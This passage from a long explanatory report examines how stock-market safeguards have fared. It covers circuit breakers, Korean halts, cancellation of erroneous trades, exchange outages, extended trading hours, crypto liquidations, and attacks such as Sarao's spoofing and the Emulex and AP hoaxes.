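The halts worked well mechanically. The exchanges stopped more than 9,000 securities promptly each time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached the public record after the halts began. Before three of the four halts, the E-mini had again hit its 5% limit overnight, so investors waiting for the opening could not tell from the futures price whether shares were likely to fall 7%. CME widened that limit to 7% in October 2020. It also agreed that, after a halt, futures would reopen five minutes before shares, so that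 stock traders could see a futures price first.

The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its best evidence is that second-to-second volatility in quotes was high before the halts and fell after each reopening to the level of other turbulent days that spring. Most stocks that hit a price band after the reopenings hit the upper one.

That evidence doesn't show whether the halts calmed the market, because volatility often subsides after a spike anyway. The group was also made up of the exchanges and FINRA, which run the system, with advisers from firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu that trade under it. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, similarly reported that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased around the same four halts, but the federation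 is the exchanges' trade body and has much the same interest in the result.

The halt of 16 March is the hardest to justify as a chance to reflect, because investors had already had the whole weekend to think and the halt added only 15 minutes. It came one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 stocks had completed an opening auction. The group considered starting the rule at 9:45 or setting a higher threshold for the first few minutes. It rejected both options because trading is often most volatile at the opening and traders had learned the existing rule.

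Two of its findings affect how far people could rely on the system in worse conditions. The five firms most active in January's auctions took a larger share of nearly all the reopening auctions than of the opening ones, so the restart depended heavily on the same few firms. The system also depended on the S&P 500, which one company calculates. The group called the index a single point of failure, even though the company runs three data centres that check each other. The company said it would have a separate organisation calculate the index independently.

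### Korea's year of halts

American shares have since come close to the first threshold without reaching it. The S&P 500 lost about 6% on 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, and 3.7% on 20 November 2026. Far more evidence comes from South Korea, where the exchange halts the main market for 20 minutes when the KOSPI index stays at least 8% below its previous close for one minute. Further thresholds are set at 15% and 20%.

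The exchange had imposed this kind of halt six times between 2000 and 2025. The halt on 6 November was the eleventh of 2026 according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026), but the tenth according to Yonhap's report in The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

The index did not behave the same way after every halt. On 4 March, soon after war broke out in Iran, the exchange stopped trading at 11:19 a.m., and the index later fell to 12.65% below its previous close, according to The Korea Herald's *Kospi, Kosdaq tumble for 2nd day on Iran war jitters*. On 23 June it was down nearly 10% shortly after trading reopened, and on 28 July it closed 10.84% lower. But on 6 November, when trading halted three minutes after the market opened, the index recovered part of its loss and closed down 6.02%, according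 to International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*.

Part of the explanation is that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make memory chips for AI computing, account for more than half of the KOSPI index. If they made up half and fell 16% while every other share stayed flat, the index would fall 8% and the exchange would stop trading in hundreds of companies with no problem of their own. An index spread over 500 companies is a better indicator of a general shortage of buyers, the problem a market-wide halt is supposed to address.

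Korea also has a rule aimed specifically at automated trading, which traders call a sidecar. When futures on the KOSPI 200 index fall by 5% or more for a minute, the exchange blocks program sell orders for five minutes while ordinary trading in shares continues. No American rule comes as close to stopping only one kind of automated trading across a whole market. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the exchange had used the rule 43 times on the KOSPI in 2026 by 30 July, compared with 26 times in 2008.

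Industry officials told Lee that shares had often kept falling after a sidecar until the full circuit breaker tripped. Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* argued that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and flood the market afterwards. The continued falls are weak evidence against the sidecar, since the exchange uses it only on days that are already bad. Its frequent use is a stronger objection. In July the exchange triggered a sidecar on the KOSPI or its smaller sister market, the Kosdaq, in ten consecutive sessions, and traders can't treat a measure used every day as a sign of an emergency. US exchanges dropped their own version in 1999.

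### Whether a threshold attracts the price

The main theoretical objection to pauses is that traders who expect one will try to sell before it starts. Suppose selling now means accepting a price 0.3% worse than waiting would, while being stuck in a halt costs a seller an expected 2%. Selling at once is worthwhile if

probability of a halt × cost of being stuck > cost of selling early

which here means any probability above 15%. Sellers with the most to lose from being stuck act first. Their orders push the index closer to the threshold, which raises the probability of a halt, and that brings in sellers who had been willing to wait. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the halt would close the market for the day, the cost of being stuck might be 5% instead of 2%, and a probability of only 6% would be enough to start the rush.

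*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how a circuit breaker can make a halt more likely even if nobody panics. In its model, investors disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow to buy more. Nobody can adjust a position during a halt, so optimists must cut their borrowing before one begins, and the price drops towards what pessimists are willing to pay. Volatility and trading rise sharply as the market nears the threshold, which makes reaching it more likely. The paper also finds support for these predictions in market data.

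An earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) says circuit breakers can raise or lower investors' overall welfare. A halt does harm when people are trading to share risk, because it prevents useful trades, and can do good when they are speculating irrationally. A regulator would need to know which kind of trading is more common that day, which is very hard to observe.

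China gave the critics their most striking example. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The breaker tripped on 4 and 7 January, and both times the index reached the 7% threshold within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it opened, and the authorities suspended the rule that night. Wang, Kim and colleagues also judge the halts a failure in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*.

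Only two percentage points separated the drop that triggered the halt from the drop that ended trading for the day, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the reopening had a strong reason to hurry. The American halts of October 1997 had similar thresholds, at about 4.5% and 7%, and trading also ended early, though sellers that day had other reasons to sell too. American thresholds are now six and seven points apart.

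China's experience led an SEC advisory subcommittee to suggest in 2016 that the first American threshold should go back up to 10%. After March 2020, the Working Group looked for a magnet effect at 7% and 13% and reported no evidence of one. It reasoned that prices kept falling past 7% after the halts and then stopped well short of 13% on three of the four days, so neither threshold seemed to draw prices toward it. The only Working Group member who had sat on the 2016 subcommittee agreed.

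The argument against a magnet effect is stronger for the 13% threshold than for the 7% threshold. On 16 March the index came within one percentage point of a 13% loss but didn't reach it, which is hard to reconcile with a strong pull toward the threshold. But a fall that continues after a halt doesn't show whether the index fell faster as it approached 7%. The group counted five days since the current price bands began on which the index lost at least 6%, and on four of them it went on to lose 7%. A magnet effect would produce that pattern, but a pandemic might also produce it without a circuit breaker.

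Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, start from the concern that shareholders may run as bank depositors do, each selling because others are. A halt is the standard tool for containing such a run because it stops falling prices from prompting more sales. The three authors add that regulators often lack a clear basis for choosing its settings. A halt that interrupts a run after a 7% fall can also give sellers a reason to hurry after a 6% fall, before trading stops.

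*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* predicts that a halt triggered at a set price draws the price towards that threshold, and finds that triggering the halt at a set level of volatility instead would lessen this effect. A seller watching the index could no longer tell how far away the halt was. But traders would lose the certainty they praised in 2020, and an exchange might have to explain why it had stopped a market that was down only 4%.

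## Cancelling trades, closing the market and reopening it

A halt prevents new trades but leaves earlier ones in place. If an investor sold shares at a penny each just before the halt, the sale stands unless the exchange cancels it, which traders call busting the trade. The seller then gets the shares back and the buyer gets the money back.

### How an exchange cancels a trade

People can cancel a trade in the records only until it settles. The United States cut the time between trade and settlement from two business days to one in May 2024, partly because of the settlement risk that had led brokers to restrict trading in January 2021. The change reduced the risk of a trader failing before paying, but it also left less time to undo a mistake.

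Each exchange rules on its own trades, and FINRA rules on those made off the exchanges. Under the stock exchange IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule*, a member must ask for a review within 30 minutes of the trade. Under FINRA's *Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a senior officer can also act without a request, normally within 30 minutes of learning of the trade and no later than the start of trading the next day. The losing party can usually appeal, unless FINRA made the ruling jointly with an exchange.

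The test depends mainly on price. FINRA's officer compares the trade with the last sale before it and looks up how large a gap counts as clearly erroneous:

| Last price, or size of the event | Regular hours, stocks without price bands | Outside regular hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
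| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

When fewer than five securities are involved, the officer can also consider news about the company, a system fault or the state of the market. When 20 or more securities are involved, FINRA and the exchanges agree on a period and a starting price for each security, and FINRA then cancels every trade at least 30% away from that price.

Price bands have replaced most reviews and cancellations of trades during the day. In 2022 exchanges limited daytime reviews for stocks that have bands, according to a filing by the exchange operator MIAX (2022). Exchanges can still review trades if the bands were missing, a member's faulty system traded outside them, a trade went through after a halt, or the reference price was wrong. People now cancel trades mostly when an automatic safeguard has failed.

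FINRA can also cancel several days of trades in a security if they all relied on the same seriously wrong information about its issuance, but it cannot cancel trades that have reached their settlement date. Suppose the error affects trading from Monday to Wednesday, and FINRA discovers it on Wednesday evening. In 2010, when settlement took three days, FINRA could have cancelled all three days' trades, but with next-day settlement it can cancel only Wednesday's.

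### What the exchanges have cancelled

After the market closed on 6 May 2010, exchange officials agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. The SEC chair first counted 286 affected securities, but the final total was over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. If a stock was at $40 before the fall, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $16 but not one at $17, though the seller at $17 had also lost more than half the value of the shares. FOW reported that many more trades at badly depressed prices were allowed to stand.

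The officials chose the 60% threshold after they knew the prices of the trades, so nobody buying that afternoon could have known which purchases would be cancelled. Exchanges then added a standing rule for events that affect 20 or more securities, and the threshold is now 30%.

That threshold did little to help Knight Capital in August 2012. Knight's router had traded in 154 stocks by mistake, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening. In most of the others, Knight had paid somewhat too much or sold somewhat too cheaply, at prices another investor might have accepted on purpose. Cancelling those trades would have moved Knight's loss to traders who had not caused it and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

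The New York Stock Exchange made the mistake itself on 24 January 2023. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), which the exchange accepted without admitting or denying the findings, reconstructs it:

1. On the evening of 23 January, staff started the backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running.
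2. An automated check failed at about 11 p.m. Staff blamed unfinished maintenance and marked the failure as resolved.
3. Overnight, the backup sent blank quotes, with a price and quantity of zero, for 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 listed securities. The main system treated these as evidence that the securities had already opened.
4. Staff found the backup running at 1:48 a.m., shut it down and restarted the main system. The blank quotes were still in a connected data system, which passed the same false information back. By about 3:33 a.m. staff believed they had fixed everything.
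5. At 9:30 a.m. the exchange skipped the opening auction for all 2,824 securities and went straight to continuous trading.

The software cancelled orders meant only for the auction and matched the remaining orders. In 84 securities the first trade was far from the going price. That trade set the reference price for the price bands, which then led to pauses in all 84. One company's shares swung more than 27% within milliseconds. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all systems were working, but its staff did not discover the missing auctions until about 10:09.

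The exchange cancelled 4,341 trades in 251 securities, according to The Washington Times (2023). The cancelled trades were in securities that had no opening auction, and were made after 9:30 but before the price bands were in place, at prices beyond the percentages the bands allow. In the 84 paused securities, the exchange re-marked about 1,369 trades instead of cancelling them, so that they would not count towards the day's high or low, according to its statement in Markets Media (2023). The exchange also paid more than $5.77 million to members who claimed losses, and a $9 million penalty in 2026.

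Those claims show that cancelling a bad trade doesn't fully restore the position before the error, because the exchange could not give an investor an auction price that had never been set.

### What cancellation cannot undo

Suppose that in the 2010 crash a trader bought 1,000 shares of the $40 stock at $15 and sold them a minute later at $30, for a profit of $15,000. Under the 60% rule, the exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the sale. The trader would then owe 1,000 shares. If the price had recovered to $39, the trader would have to spend $39,000 to buy shares that had sold for $30,000, and would lose $9,000.

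The exchanges could cancel the second trade too, but its buyer may have sold the shares to someone else, and each further cancellation would affect someone less connected to the mistake. Cancellations can also undo one side of a hedge. A firm that bought a cheap fund and sold E-mini futures against it could lose the fund purchase and be left with only the futures position, because the futures trades were not cancelled.

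In both cases, the person hurt had been buying when hardly anyone else would. If such buyers expect their trades to be cancelled, they have good reason not to buy in the next crash. A threshold fixed in advance lets them work out which purchases are safe from cancellation. This is a strong argument for the 30% rule, even though the rule leaves some victims without a remedy.

Cancellation rules rely on price to identify harmful trades. This is reasonable for a typing error or a shortage of buyers, but it fails when a program spends all day buying shares in the wrong company at the market price, whether through a fault or on purpose. The firm's own limits have to stop those trades, because they can't be cancelled afterwards as clearly erroneous.

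### Reopening

To reopen a stock, an exchange usually holds an auction, in which its software chooses the price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose these orders arrive after a pause:

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that can trade |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $93 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| $94 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| $95 | 3,000 | 13,000 | 3,000 |

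The stock reopens at $94. If the firms behind half the buy orders cannot reconnect, buyers want 3,500 shares at $94, and the same method may produce a lower price even though nobody's opinion of the company has changed. The exchange therefore needs a working system, a correct record of which orders are still live, and enough traders able to send new ones.

The Tokyo Stock Exchange lacked the last two on 1 October 2020. The *Investigation Report* (2020) from its parent company, Japan Exchange Group, explains why a failed memory card closed the market for a whole day. A committee of the group's independent outside directors wrote the report. The committee relied on the company's own account of events but criticised the exchange's preparations.

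The card failed at 7:04 a.m. in a storage device that much of the trading system shared. A second device should have taken over within 30 seconds, but a setting carried over from the previous generation of the system prevented this. The supplier had changed what the setting did and had not corrected the manual. Tests before the launch had not reproduced this kind of failure.

At 8:36 the exchange announced that it would suspend trading. Staff could not use the normal controls because the screens depended on the broken device. An emergency command, designed for use when the screens failed, also depended on a file stored on that device, so at 8:54 staff cut the network connection between the exchange and its members.

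That kept new orders out, but the matching software kept running. At 9:00 it executed orders it had received since 8:00, and for about a minute the exchange published some of the results. It later declared them invalid. By 9:26 engineers had forced the second device to take over, and the screens worked again.

The exchange now had a working system, but both ways of restarting it would cause problems. If staff restored the connection without rebooting, the system would send members reports of trades that the exchange had just declared invalid. If they rebooted it first, it would lose every order, while members' own systems would still list those orders as sent. Members would then have to resend them using a procedure that many had never tried.

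The exchange asked members whether they could resend their orders. Those that could accounted for no more than about 38% of trading value, below the 50% in the contingency plan, and all of them were overseas securities firms. Online brokers, through which most individuals traded, said they could not. Neither the exchange nor a supplier to many smaller brokers had ever tested the procedure. At 11:45 the exchange announced that it would stay closed for the day, and it reopened normally the next morning.

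The committee thought the closure was reasonable in the circumstances but preventable. It found that an emergency stop should work in any situation, so this one should not have depended on the same storage as the system it was meant to stop. It also thought trading might have resumed that day if the exchange and its members had agreed on a restart procedure and practised it. Isolating a system without stopping it cleanly can leave people with a worse problem.

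The Tokyo exchange has since agreed on rules for a restart, set out in Japan Exchange Group's *Trading resumption through a system reboot*. Trades stand if the system processed and reported them normally before the failure. The exchange cancels all outstanding orders, and members generally send them again. It also resets reference prices to that morning's levels, even if shares have moved a long way since. This makes the restart simpler but leaves some reference prices out of date.

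Reconnecting can also cause a failure. In August 2013 another exchange, NYSE Arca, connected to and disconnected from the processor that combines prices for Nasdaq-listed stocks more than 20 times, using up much of the processor's capacity. Protos' *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca to start 23/5 trading next week* links this to the "flash freeze" of 22 August, when trading in those stocks stopped for about three hours.

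### Closures that lasted days

American stock exchanges have stayed shut much longer than Tokyo's did. They closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed many people who worked in finance and destroyed communication lines in lower Manhattan. Exchanges and firms tested their connections over the weekend and reopened on Monday 17 September. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 7.1% that day and about 14% over the week, then regained its pre-attack level by mid-November.

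Hurricane Sandy closed the exchanges on 29 and 30 October 2012. The New York Stock Exchange had first planned to close only its floor and trade its stocks electronically, but it abandoned the plan just before the storm, after firms raised concerns about staff safety and switching to a backup arrangement they had barely used. When trading resumed on 31 October, the S&P 500 ended the day almost unchanged from the previous Friday's close.

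A closure costs investors more if they cannot wait to trade. A pension fund that needs $10 million to pay pensions could borrow it for six days at 5% a year for about $8,200. An investor who borrowed to buy shares and cannot sell them as their value falls might lose everything. There is no good estimate of the total cost of either closure, because much of the trading took place later and the price falls of September 2001 reflected the attacks as well as the closure.

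The economy absorbed both closures, which is good evidence that people can stop stock trading for several days. But the trading firms and their software came back largely intact both times, so neither closure shows how a market would reopen if people no longer trusted the programs that provide most of its quotes. Reopening would also take longer in that case, and long closures encourage trading elsewhere. When the New York Stock Exchange shut for more than four months in 1914, brokers began dealing in the street outside.

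### The shrinking nightly stop

US exchanges have always closed at night, which gives people time to repair systems and correct records without interrupting trading. From the evening of Sunday 6 December, Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and several smaller exchanges plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, which would shorten the daily break to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m. New York time.

Nasdaq and NYSE Arca currently trade from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays, so they are closed for 88 hours a week. The new timetable cuts this to 53 hours, mostly by shortening the weeknight break from eight hours to one. The weekend closure falls from 56 hours to 49.

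The main New York Stock Exchange will keep its present hours but is developing a separate platform for trading tokenised shares (digital tokens that represent shares) around the clock, according to UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*. US shares already trade overnight on private venues. That trading made up only 0.9% of US share volume in August, but its average daily volume had more than quadrupled in a year.

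The finance professor Bidisha Chakrabarty estimates in Gupta's *Nasdaq, NYSE to begin 23-hour US stock trading on December 6* that about 80% of overnight US stock trading comes from the Asia-Pacific region. She says the gap between buying and selling prices has been about three times as wide overnight as in the regular session.

Many firms are not ready for the new hours. Protos' *Survey says Wall Street isn’t ready for 23/5 trading hours* reports that, in an October industry survey of 268 firms, 60% did not plan to support them and 42% expected their settlement work to need more than an hour of downtime, which would not fit into the break. It also found that only two of 13 large retail brokers had announced support from the first day. The clearing house for US shares has already extended its hours to run from 8 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, according to Asset Servicing Times' *DTCC’s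 NSCC extends clearing hours to 24/5 model*.

The New York Stock Exchange's failure in 2023 shows how a long overnight closure helps staff deal with faults. At 1:48 a.m. they found that the backup system was running, and they restarted the main system within about half an hour, while the market was closed. On an exchange trading overnight, the same restart would interrupt live trading. Even so, the New York staff missed the remaining fault, although they had seven hours left before the opening. Exchanges also use the night to update their records for events such as share splits, and Nasdaq has acknowledged that the one-hour pause will leave less time for this.

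Cancelling trades will become harder too. In 2010 officials agreed on the 60% rule after the regular close, when few of the affected shares were changing hands. Under the new timetable, a ruling at 10 p.m. would come after the next session had begun. Nasdaq plans to apply its existing cancellation rules overnight, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). Those rules may conflict with the new 20% price bands. A $100 stock could trade at $92 without leaving its band, but under FINRA's table a trade 8% from the last sale is clearly erroneous. Someone may have to decide overnight whether to cancel a trade that the bands allowed.

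The exchanges have kept some protections. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca will refuse market orders overnight, so every order must state a worst acceptable price. Trading will not pause automatically, but the exchange that lists a stock can halt it, and the halt then lasts until the session ends at 4 a.m. The SEC reasoned that more buyers and sellers would likely be present when trading resumed. The listing exchange can therefore restore most of the former overnight closure for a single stock when it decides this is necessary.

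### Crypto markets, which never close

Crypto markets have no closing time and, according to Protos, stop only after hacks or for a few minutes of maintenance every couple of weeks. Transfers on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, usually become final within seconds or minutes, and no clearing house or exchange officer has the authority to cancel them.

Many crypto traders use borrowed money. Someone who puts down $1,000 to hold $10,000 of Bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10%. The platform's software sells the position a little before that point, at whatever price it can get. This sale is called a liquidation. One liquidation can push the price down far enough to cause the next, much as stop orders did in the E-mini in 2010.

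On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods shortly after the US stock market closed. Within 24 hours, crypto platforms liquidated more than $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass. Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth, and some smaller coins lost over half their value within minutes. When some platforms could not find enough buyers, their software also closed the positions of traders who were making money. Some of those traders had been using the positions to offset losses elsewhere, so they lost their hedges, as the buyer of the cancelled fund would have.

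Stock investors could do little about the announcement until Sunday evening, when futures reopened. By then Trump had softened his tone, and on Monday the S&P 500 recovered more than half of Friday's 2.7% fall. The weekend probably prevented some forced selling, but stocks are hard to compare with crypto because crypto traders had borrowed far more relative to their deposits. No exchange had the power to cancel trades across the whole crypto market, so any remedy came from individual platforms. Binance, the largest, paid about $283 million to customers whose collateral had collapsed in price on Binance but held its value better elsewhere.

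People have sometimes reversed crypto transactions when a delay gave them time to act. In June 2016 an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's code locked the money for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write a change to the ledger that returned the money, and most of the network adopted it. A minority refused, and their version of the ledger still exists, with its own currency.

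In other cases the operators were few enough to act quickly. After a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, in May 2025, the companies that run Sui's computers refused to process transactions from the thief's accounts. This froze about $160 million, which they later voted to recover. The thief had already moved the remaining $60 million or so to another blockchain, beyond the companies' control.

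In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion of ether from the platform Bybit. They could move it without any built-in delay, and Ethereum's thousands of independent operators did not block it. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that other platforms and token issuers had frozen about 4% of the money.

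## How the safeguards have fared against deliberate attack by people

Unlike the Bybit theft, nearly all the failures in share and futures markets described so far were accidents. An accident usually ends soon after someone finds the cause, but an attacker can lie to investigators, change brokers and start again. The four best-documented attacks on these markets are a futures trader's fake orders, two pieces of false news and a wave of hacking at Japanese brokers.

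### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. He made part of his money by spoofing, which means placing orders that you intend to cancel before they trade. A large fake order to sell makes other traders think supply has grown, so some lower their prices. The spoofer buys at the lower price and cancels the fake order.

In November 2016 Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to two of the 22 charges against him. The wire fraud charge covered his whole scheme, from January 2009 to April 2014. The spoofing charge covered a single day, 10 March 2014, when he placed five sell orders worth about $140 million in total. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) puts his illegal gains at at least $12.9 million. Neither conviction was for causing the crash of 6 May 2010.

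According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015), which rests on an FBI agent's sworn statement, the exchange, CME, noticed Sarao early on and contacted him in March 2009 about orders he was entering and cancelling before the market opened. A year later CME warned his broker about 1,613 error messages in five minutes, all concerning orders that no longer existed. The broker's compliance staff saw that he was using an automated program to delete huge numbers of orders, and the broker told him this was not allowed. Sarao apologised and claimed he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did all day. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, CME reminded him that orders had to be genuine. He told his broker that he had phoned the exchange and "told em to kiss my ass".

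British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao on 21 April 2015, more than six years after CME's first query. The court order described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) found that he was still trying to manipulate prices four days before the arrest. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) says he traded E-minis on at least 800 days and made about $40 million from them, including profits from legitimate trades.

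Every order carried a code identifying the trader, so his broker and the exchange knew who he was, and either could have cut him off. But each order was valid and within the exchange's size limit, and traders routinely and legally cancel orders. To stop him, somebody had to conclude that he never meant to trade, and he repeatedly denied it. He told a German exchange that he entered and deleted every order by hand. In 2014 he told the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that he "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market, when he had placed nearly 20,000 of them.

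The kill switch at Sarao's firm was useless because it works only if somebody there wants the trading to stop, and he was the only employee. He also used four brokers in turn, so one broker's refusal would not necessarily have kept him out of the market.

### Did Sarao contribute to the crash?

On the day of the crash, Sarao ran his spoofing program continuously from 12:17 p.m. to 2:40 p.m. New York time, and his fake orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. When he cancelled them, they were nearly as large as all the visible buy orders combined. In the civil case, he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The CFTC's expert, Terence Hendershott of the University of California, Berkeley, reached the same conclusion in testimony quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*.

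Sarao made his admission as part of a settlement and had much to gain from agreeing, which weakens it as evidence. The timing also counts against a leading role in the crash. He withdrew his main block of orders about five minutes before the E-mini reached its low, although according to the FBI agent's statement he placed smaller fake orders until 2:45.

In a draft paper, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the government's theory using every change to the E-mini order book, measured to the millisecond. Sarao's main orders sat several price levels above the market, so the researchers looked at whether imbalances that far from the current price predict later price moves. They found little or no relationship, and any effect was minuscule. They judged it "highly unlikely" that he could have caused the crash, and thought the mutual fund company's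 sale into a nervous market explained it well enough. However, they could not rule out that some programs read those distant orders and withdrew because of them.

The finance professor Craig Pirrong made a different objection, reported in FindKnowDo's *Finance Professor Calls CFTC Allegations That Nav Sarao Caused Flash Crash "Outrageous"*. The government said prices fell when Sarao turned his program on and rebounded by about the same amount when he turned it off. Pirrong pointed out that this would make prices swing back and forth instead of driving them steadily down.

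Sarao's profits suggest that his effect on prices was real but small. On the 12 days the CFTC used as examples, he traded $7.8 billion of contracts and made about $530,000 a day on average. That is roughly $4 for each contract bought or sold, while the smallest possible price move changes a contract's value by $12.50. He also ran the program for more than three hours on each of 27 April, 4 May and 5 May 2010 and no crash followed, so his orders were clearly not enough to cause one on their own. They may have been one of several things that left the market short of buyers on 6 May, but the data are not enough to determine how much they mattered.

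Whatever his part in the crash, CME's five-second pause did nothing to stop Sarao, who went on spoofing for nearly five years.

### False news

Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, had sold 3,000 borrowed shares of Emulex, a Californian technology company, at about $80 each. By 24 August 2000 the price was above $113 and he was losing more than $97,000. That evening he e-mailed a fake press release to Internet Wire, a distribution service where he had recently worked. In it he claimed that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the company would restate a reported profit as a loss, and that the SEC was investigating its accounts.

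According to the SEC (2000), Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning, and a news service carried a headline from it at 10:13. Over the next 16 minutes investors traded 2.3 million shares and the price fell from about $104 to $43. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it the release was false. Shares reopened that afternoon, briefly reached $130 and closed at $105.75, 6.5% below the previous day's close, according to CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000).

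Investors who had sold during those 16 minutes were left with their losses. A Nasdaq spokesman told CNNfn that SEC rules did not let the exchange cancel trades made before the halt. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million, or about $48 for each share traded. Most of that money went to people who bought Emulex cheaply without knowing that anything was wrong. Jakob made $241,000, partly by buying more shares just before the halt.

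The FBI arrested him within a week. A judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison in August 2001, and he agreed to pay about $456,000 in repaid gains, interest and penalties, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). Even if all of that money had gone to the victims, it would have covered about 0.4% of their losses.

Today's price bands would pause a stock like Emulex long before it lost 59% of its value. But a pause lasts five or ten minutes, and Emulex's denial didn't bring about a halt until 16 minutes after the headline. If nobody corrects the story during the pause, the reopening auction can set a lower price. The same false story could now mislead software as well. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that three language models sold their whole holding after reading Jakob's release.

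The second hoax moved the whole market. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by about 1% within a few minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 lost roughly $136 billion of market value. The news agency and the White House denied the report almost at once, and prices had nearly recovered within about five minutes of starting to fall. Programs that read headlines probably did some of the selling, though it is unclear how much.

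The 1% fall was far too small to trigger a market-wide halt or give exchanges grounds to cancel trades. People who sold in those minutes, including some whose stop orders triggered automatic sales, lost money to whoever bought from them. The lie was quickly disproved because thousands of people could check whether the White House had blown up. A false claim about a company's accounts or a bank's solvency would take longer to disprove.

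A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. US prosecutors announced charges against two of its members in March 2016, almost three years later, but believed both men were in Syria, where American police could not arrest them.

### Hijacked brokerage accounts in Japan

In early 2025 Japanese investors began to find trades in their brokerage accounts that they had not made. Criminals had lured customers to copies of their brokers' websites and collected their passwords. According to Finance Magnates' *Japan's Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May*, they then logged in, sold the customers' holdings and used the money to buy thinly traded stocks that the criminals already held, which pushed up the price.

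Japan's markets regulator, the Financial Services Agency (2025), counted 6,380 hijacked accounts and 3,505 unauthorised trades from January to April. The Japan Times (2025) reported that monthly trades rose from 39 in January to 2,746 in April, a figure the agency later raised to 2,910. There were 2,289 in May. *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected* (2025) put the total at 7,139 trades worth ¥571 billion by the end of June. If the rest of the increase in the total came from June trades, there were fewer than 1,200 that month.

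These yen totals overstate the losses. For January to April, they add about ¥161 billion of sales to ¥144 billion of purchases. If a hijacker sells ¥3 million of a customer's shares and spends all the proceeds on shares in a small company, the total rises by ¥6 million, but the customer loses ¥1.5 million if the new shares then lose half their value.

Brokers' checks on price, size and credit did little to stop this, because the orders came from existing accounts and used money those accounts held. Brokers treated anyone with the password as the customer. They responded by requiring a second proof of identity at login, and the number of unauthorised trades fell from May. The timing suggests that the new logins helped, but they may explain only part of the fall, because the regulator had also published warnings by then. On 15 October 2025 the Financial Services Agency amended its guidelines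 to make brokers use login methods that still protect a customer who has been tricked by a fake website.

Customers and brokers shared the losses. Ten large firms planned to pay some compensation, according to The Japan Times. That summer, Japanese newspapers reported that the big branch-based brokers would restore customers' holdings in full, while some of the largest online brokers would pay about half of the loss in cash. To restore the holdings, a broker had to buy the shares back at its own expense. In November 2025, Japanese police announced the first arrests, of two people suspected of using hijacked accounts to raise a share price.

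### What ended each attack

| Attack | Time to detect | Time to stop | Trades undone? | Culprit found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarao, 2009–2015 | CME queried his orders within three months | Over six years | No | Yes, and convicted |
| Emulex, 2000 | 59 minutes after publication | The same 59 minutes | No | Yes, within a week |
| Associated Press, 2013 | Minutes | Minutes | No | Named after three years, not arrested |
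| Japanese accounts, 2025 | Weeks, often by the victims | Falling after about four months | Not on the exchange; brokers compensated some victims | Two arrests, for a small part of it |

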